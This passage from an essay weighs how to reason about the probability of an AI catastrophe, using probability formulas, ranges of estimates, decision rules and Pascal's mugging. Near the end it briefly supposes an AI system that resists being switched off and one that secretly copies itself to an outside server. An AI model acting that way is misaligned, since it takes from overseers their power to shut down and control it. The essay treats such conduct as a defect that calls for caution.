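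The Thiokol engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Price argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but that we have to use them anyway when "doing nothing" is one of the options. His slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously.

Price admits that the engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence. The downsides of caution also differ. NASA would have lost very little by waiting for warmer weather, so the engineers were right to urge delay whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Halting AI development could sacrifice a great deal, so it matters much more whether an estimate is ten times too high.

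A disagreement about who bears the burden of proof underlies this dispute. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one would be worse, while courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so anyone who dismisses the danger needs to be very sure. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, because they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But this principle doesn't clearly favour either side, because a state that lets a company release a superintelligence exposes people to danger based on the belief that the system is safe, which reasonable people can also reject.

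Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the essay replied that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor may have evidence that doesn't depend on forecasting superintelligence, but they are still making a claim about what is likely.

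People can also hide what they think more easily when they avoid numbers. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that some prefer "the cloak of vagueness that comes with natural language", but that he would love to be pinned down so that others could improve on his estimates. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* retells a story about the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. An adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success, meaning 25%, but President Kennedy thought the phrase meant better odds and approved the plan. "Negligible" is also vague, since it could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

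Numbers can also confuse people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Ord's argument is a good reason for experts to publish and explain their estimates, but not for anyone else to adopt them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate needs support as much as a high one does. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined scientific reports that give catastrophes a tiny probability, such as those on whether experiments at the Large Hadron Collider could threaten humanity. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe only if its own argument is sound. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

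P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose an argument shows that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 10%. The overall probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

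Serious flaws in expert work are common enough to matter when judging a risk estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also report that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives may depend on them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to treat a number that small as the real probability of disaster.

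Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability. They answer that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The effect is reversed for extremely high estimates. If an argument concludes that doom is 99.99% likely, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 20% risk of doom if it is, the overall probability falls to about 92%. A middling estimate hardly changes, so an estimate of 10% becomes 10.2% if there is a 1% chance of a flaw and a 30% risk of doom if there is one.

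The formula is more useful for showing that a figure is unjustified than for replacing it. The 10% risk in the first example was a guess, and if we guess 1% instead, the total drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we can't use a model to work out how likely that same model is to be wrong. This matters more for AI, where most arguments have far more than a 1% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10% but is as likely to be flawed as sound. If the risk could be anything from 1% to 50% when the argument is flawed, the overall probability could be anything from 5.5% to 30%.

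A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. In the one-in-a-million example, a second argument that is equally reliable and reaches the same figure would reduce the chance that both are flawed to one in 10,000. The overall risk would then be about one in 90,000. Two arguments that share an assumption about how AI systems form their goals would lower the risk far less, because the same mistake could make both wrong.

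### A range instead of a number

Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people do not know the probabilities of the possible outcomes and have no sound way to work them out. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations, applies this idea to P(doom). It argues that P(doom) percentages give an illusion of precision, but says people can still state them if everyone understands that they express confidence and are not like lottery odds.

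People who can't give one probability may still be able to give a range, called an imprecise probability. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give the example of someone who thinks that an AI model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. She considers this at least as likely as getting two heads from two coin flips and at most as likely as getting heads on one flip. Her range doesn't commit her to its midpoint, 37.5%. Wilson and colleagues add that she should say how strong the knowledge behind her range is.

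Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the AI researchers' answers in the 2024 survey covered the same range. But a spread of opinions is not enough to justify an imprecise probability. Each researcher may have had an exact figure in mind, and they may all have made the same mistake. Anyone who adopts the range has to argue that the evidence rules out figures outside it.

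A range also doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of, like the museum guard's tunnel. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, note that theories of imprecise probability start from a fixed list of possible states of the world. They propose giving each state a "degree of membership" in the list, between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so a person can take a strange possibility more seriously without taking the others less seriously. For possibilities missing from the list, they suggest setting limits on how good or bad the result could be. With superintelligence, the lower limit would presumably have to be extinction or something worse, which would give little reassurance.

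### One policy under several rules

Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A policy would halve the risk but cost 1, or 1% of what is at stake, whatever happened. If *p* is the risk without the policy,

expected value without the policy = 100 × (1 − *p*),

expected value with the policy = 100 × (1 − *p*/2) − 1.

The policy gains 50*p* and costs 1, so it pays when *p* is above 2%.

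| Risk without the policy | Expected value without it | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98.5 |
| 2% | 98 | 98 |
| 10% | 90 | 94 |
| 25% | 75 | 86.5 |

Someone whose estimate ranges from 1% to 25% can't use expected value to decide on the policy, because its expected value is negative at 1% and positive at 25%. She gave a range because her evidence didn't support any single figure, so she can't justify adopting the policy by using the midpoint, 13%.

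*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a rule called maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in your range. Neither option here has the higher expected value across the whole range, so the rule allows both. This result reflects the evidence accurately, but it doesn't help a minister who has to vote.

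Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares maximality with several other rules, including E-admissibility, which allows an option only if it is best at some probability in the range. The two rules agree here when there are only two options. They differ if we add a weaker policy that costs 0.6 and removes a quarter of the risk. E-admissibility rules this policy out because it is never the best of the three, since doing nothing is better below 2% and the stronger policy is better above it. Maximality allows it because neither of the others beats it across the whole range. A government that likes compromises might therefore prefer maximality, but the weaker policy would be second best at most, whatever the risk is.

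Other rules do select one option. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst result is least bad, so the choice depends on what counts as a result. If results are final outcomes, the worst is a catastrophe with or without the policy, worth −1 with it and 0 without it, so maximin favors rejecting the policy. This holds even if the policy cuts the risk from 25% to almost nothing, because maximin doesn't take into account how likely the worst result is. If results are expected values, the worst figures in the range are 75 without the policy and 86.5 with it, so maximin favors adopting the policy. This version is known as Γ-maximin. People who say we should prepare for the worst need to specify which version they mean.

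Under minimax regret, you choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best alternative. If the risk is really 1%, adopting the policy does 0.5 worse than doing nothing. If it is really 25%, doing nothing does 11.5 worse than adopting the policy. You would therefore adopt it. Minimax regret is less pessimistic than Γ-maximin. If the range were 1% to 2.5%, the worst-case regret would be 0.5 for adopting the policy and 0.25 for doing nothing, so you would reject the policy under minimax regret but still adopt it under Γ-maximin.

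Under a precautionary rule, we should take affordable measures against a disaster once its probability reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the rule supports the policy, because the whole range is at or above it. With a threshold of 5%, the rule gives no answer, because the range falls on both sides. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) likewise argues that we can't confidently apply a precautionary principle to AI systems that might be able to suffer if we can't tell which side of the threshold they are on.

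Dropping the threshold and requiring precautions against any possible disaster could forbid both restricting AI and doing nothing, because a restriction might also lead to disaster. For example, restricting AI in one country might leave a more reckless country in the lead. Jonas's rule that the bad prognosis should take precedence had the same problem.

| Rule | Verdict for a range of 1% to 25% |
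|---|---|
| Expected value | Undecided, because the policy pays only above 2% |
| Maximality | Either option is allowed |
| Maximin over final outcomes | Reject the policy |
| Γ-maximin | Adopt the policy |
| Minimax regret | Adopt the policy |
| Precaution with a 1% threshold | Adopt the policy |
| Precaution with a 5% threshold | Undecided |

There may be no way to prove that one of these rules is right. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-universal agreement that we should discard any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. They say there are at most reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, and no single best way. Maximin over final outcomes seems a poor candidate here, though, because it would rule out almost any safeguard that requires some sacrifice and might fail.

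All these verdicts assume that the policy halves the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can't tell from a P(doom) what difference a policy would make. We can ask what would happen if nobody intervened to stop an asteroid, but there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons. A policy's effect matters as much as the risk itself. A policy that costs 1 and removes only a twentieth of the risk is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%, rather than 2%, and a policy that increases the risk is never worthwhile.

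### Pascal's mugging

People who rely on expected value can also end up giving up a great deal for almost no chance of a benefit. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet, which contains £100, and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he will keep his word. If he promises more than £100 trillion, the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive. He can make up for any lower probability by promising more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

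Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments about extinction that count everyone who might ever live. Suppose a policy halves the risk of extinction but sacrifices 1% of everything good in this century. If only this century counts, the policy is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%. If a million equally good centuries could follow, the sacrifice is about a hundred-millionth of what extinction would destroy, and the policy is worthwhile when the risk is above one in 50 million. Almost any sacrifice would then be worthwhile, and nobody could show that the risk was too low to justify it.

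Price replies that the objection doesn't really apply to AI, because the probabilities claimed are "very far from tiny". If the risk is 10%, preventing it is more like buying fire insurance than paying a mugger. This reply can't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it relies on estimates they reject. But it would also work if the risk were only 0.1%. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion needs an argument strong enough to support that figure, and the formula for flawed arguments shows how hard this is.

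The formula does little to help the mugger, even though your reasons for distrusting him could also be flawed. A possible flaw in an argument substantially raises an event's probability only if the event would be fairly likely once the argument failed. If your argument against the mugger contained a mistake, he would still almost certainly not bring you £100 trillion. Likewise, a gap in the proof that a new toothpaste is safe would not be a reason to expect it to end the world.

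Price's reply also concerns the probability of disaster, whereas a person deciding what to do needs the probability that her action will prevent one. Gowers imagined mathematicians together lowering the risk by 0.1%. A single mathematician might lower it by one in a billion, which would still save about eight lives in expectation. That looks more like Pascal's mugging, since she will almost certainly make no difference. But if a million people each lowered the risk by that much and the effects added up, the total reduction would be 0.1%. A million people who handed their wallets to the stranger would save no one if he were lying.

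### When a decision needs a number

Officials who divide a fixed budget between AI safety and pandemics need numbers, or at least ratios. A government also needs fairly exact figures when the costs and benefits of a policy are close.

In many other cases, bounds on the risk are enough. Suppose the risk is between 1% and 25%, and preventing a certain catastrophe is worth 100. A policy that halves the risk is then worth between 0.5 and 12.5. It is worthwhile at every estimate in the range if it costs less than 0.5, and at none if it costs more than 12.5. Decision-makers need to know more about the risk only if the cost falls between those figures. The same approach can settle some disputes between people with very different estimates. A person who says 2% and a person who says 17% should both accept the policy at a cost of 0.4, but only the second should accept it at a cost of 5.

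Narayanan and Kapoor would accept only policies that help even if the risk is negligible, so in effect they use a lower bound of about zero. This excludes the policy that costs 0.4, although its benefits would exceed its cost at any risk between 1% and 25%. To defend that policy against them, its supporters would have to show that the risk is at least 0.8%, which is easier than showing that it is 10%, but still not easy.

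Some decisions don't require a probability. If two designs for an AI system are equally useful and cost the same, but only one could ever resist being switched off, engineers should build the other, because it is never worse and might be better. Most safeguards, however, cost money or make the system less useful, and the mere possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to justify them.

Consent can also matter apart from the odds, but an objection to superintelligence based on consent still requires at least a rough lower bound on the danger. A surgeon may not try an experimental operation on a patient who refuses it, even if she correctly believes it would probably help him. People might object in the same way to a company that exposes them to a superintelligence without their agreement. But drivers and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to it, and hardly anyone wants to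 ban them all, so the objection has to be that the danger from superintelligence is unusually large.

A known defect can be reason enough to act. If engineers discover that an AI system has secretly copied itself to an outside server, the company can withdraw it without estimating the probability of a takeover. An airline can likewise ground a plane with a cracked wing without estimating the probability of a crash, because it has other planes. If the plane were the only way out of a city about to flood, the passengers would need to know how likely the wing was to break.
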